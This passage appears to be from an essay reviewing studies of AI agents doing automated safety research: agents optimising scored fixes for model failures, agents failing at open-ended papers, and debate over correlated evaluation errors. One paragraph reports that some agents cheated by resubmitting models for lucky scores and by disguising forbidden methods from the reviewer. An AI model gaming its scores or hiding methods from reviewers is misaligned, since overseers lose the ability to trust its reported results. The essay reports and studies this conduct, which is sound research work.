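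For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also beat the original model on a separate test that the agents were not told about. The selected methods mostly remained effective in longer conversations with an automated auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to other tests, which is further evidence that a single benchmark is a poor target.

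The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. The contest was unequal because the researchers had up to eight hours to design a method but no chance to test and revise it, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues sensibly treat the results as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would build the tests, agents would search for methods, and people would refine what the agents find. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

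About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported results. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to evade detection could do much more damage.

### Automated researchers without a score

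The same model did badly when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's answer as if for a leading conference.

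Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original researchers, and then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers found many of the flaws that human reviewers later identified. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the study, which is what it needed. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

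| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce ten specified failures | Answer two open-ended questions |
| Feedback during the work | A score for each method | Written reviews from AI systems |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per failure | One final paper per question |
| Final judge | Tests and automated audits | An author of the original paper |
| Standard | Beat the original model and the best human idea | Acceptance at a leading conference |

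Both studies used the same model, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the contrast. But the studies differed in their standards as well as their feedback. Conference reviewers value originality, so they might also have rejected a method that reduced a model's flattery with a familiar technique. Of the agents' methods for reducing flattery, 98% followed one established approach.

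Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that AI had written the answers, and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had very similar problems, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Before the experiment, 12 of the collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the agents would write a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance, so the agents' failure did not seem certain in advance. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test several.

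### Will automation widen the gap?

Chen and colleagues themselves say that research on ELK and on supervising very capable systems is hard to supervise, and they chose failures that tests can measure instead. If agents can work on such failures for a few dollars an hour, companies and funders will get far more visible results from this work than from work on problems nobody can score. Bob could then produce a hundred times as much, while Alice would still be stuck.

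Bowkis and colleagues argue that the harder work includes deciding what the visible results mean. They worry most about judging how well a proxy, such as an honesty test, reflects what people care about, and about combining pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that such a model passes all three is one in 1,000 if the tests' mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same dangerous models. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate that chance a hundredfold, even with the correct error rate for each test.

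Automation could make this mistake more likely. Agents with the same training will tend to make similar errors, and they can produce more studies than anyone can check for shared flaws. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people fail to notice. Human researchers also share errors, but in many sciences later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not happen in alignment, because a company that trusts a mistaken assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Garriga-Alonso disagrees because he expects developers to survive their mistakes and learn from them. He and Soares disagree about the same question, which neither study of automated research can settle.

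Automation could also push researchers the other way, toward problems that agents can't solve, because people will earn less credit for solving scored problems once agents can do so reliably. In the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, this would be like lowering the reward for entering a race that a much stronger competitor has already joined. Some unscored problems may also become scorable. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. AI reviewers might help with open-ended work too, since they found real flaws in the agents' papers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or reject everything.

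The gap in output will probably widen in the short run, because the agents are cheap to run and can already work on the scored problems. The gap in human attention could widen or narrow, depending on whether funders will support people like Alice through years with little to show, and whether they respond to the agents' results by moving researchers to harder problems or by employing fewer of them.
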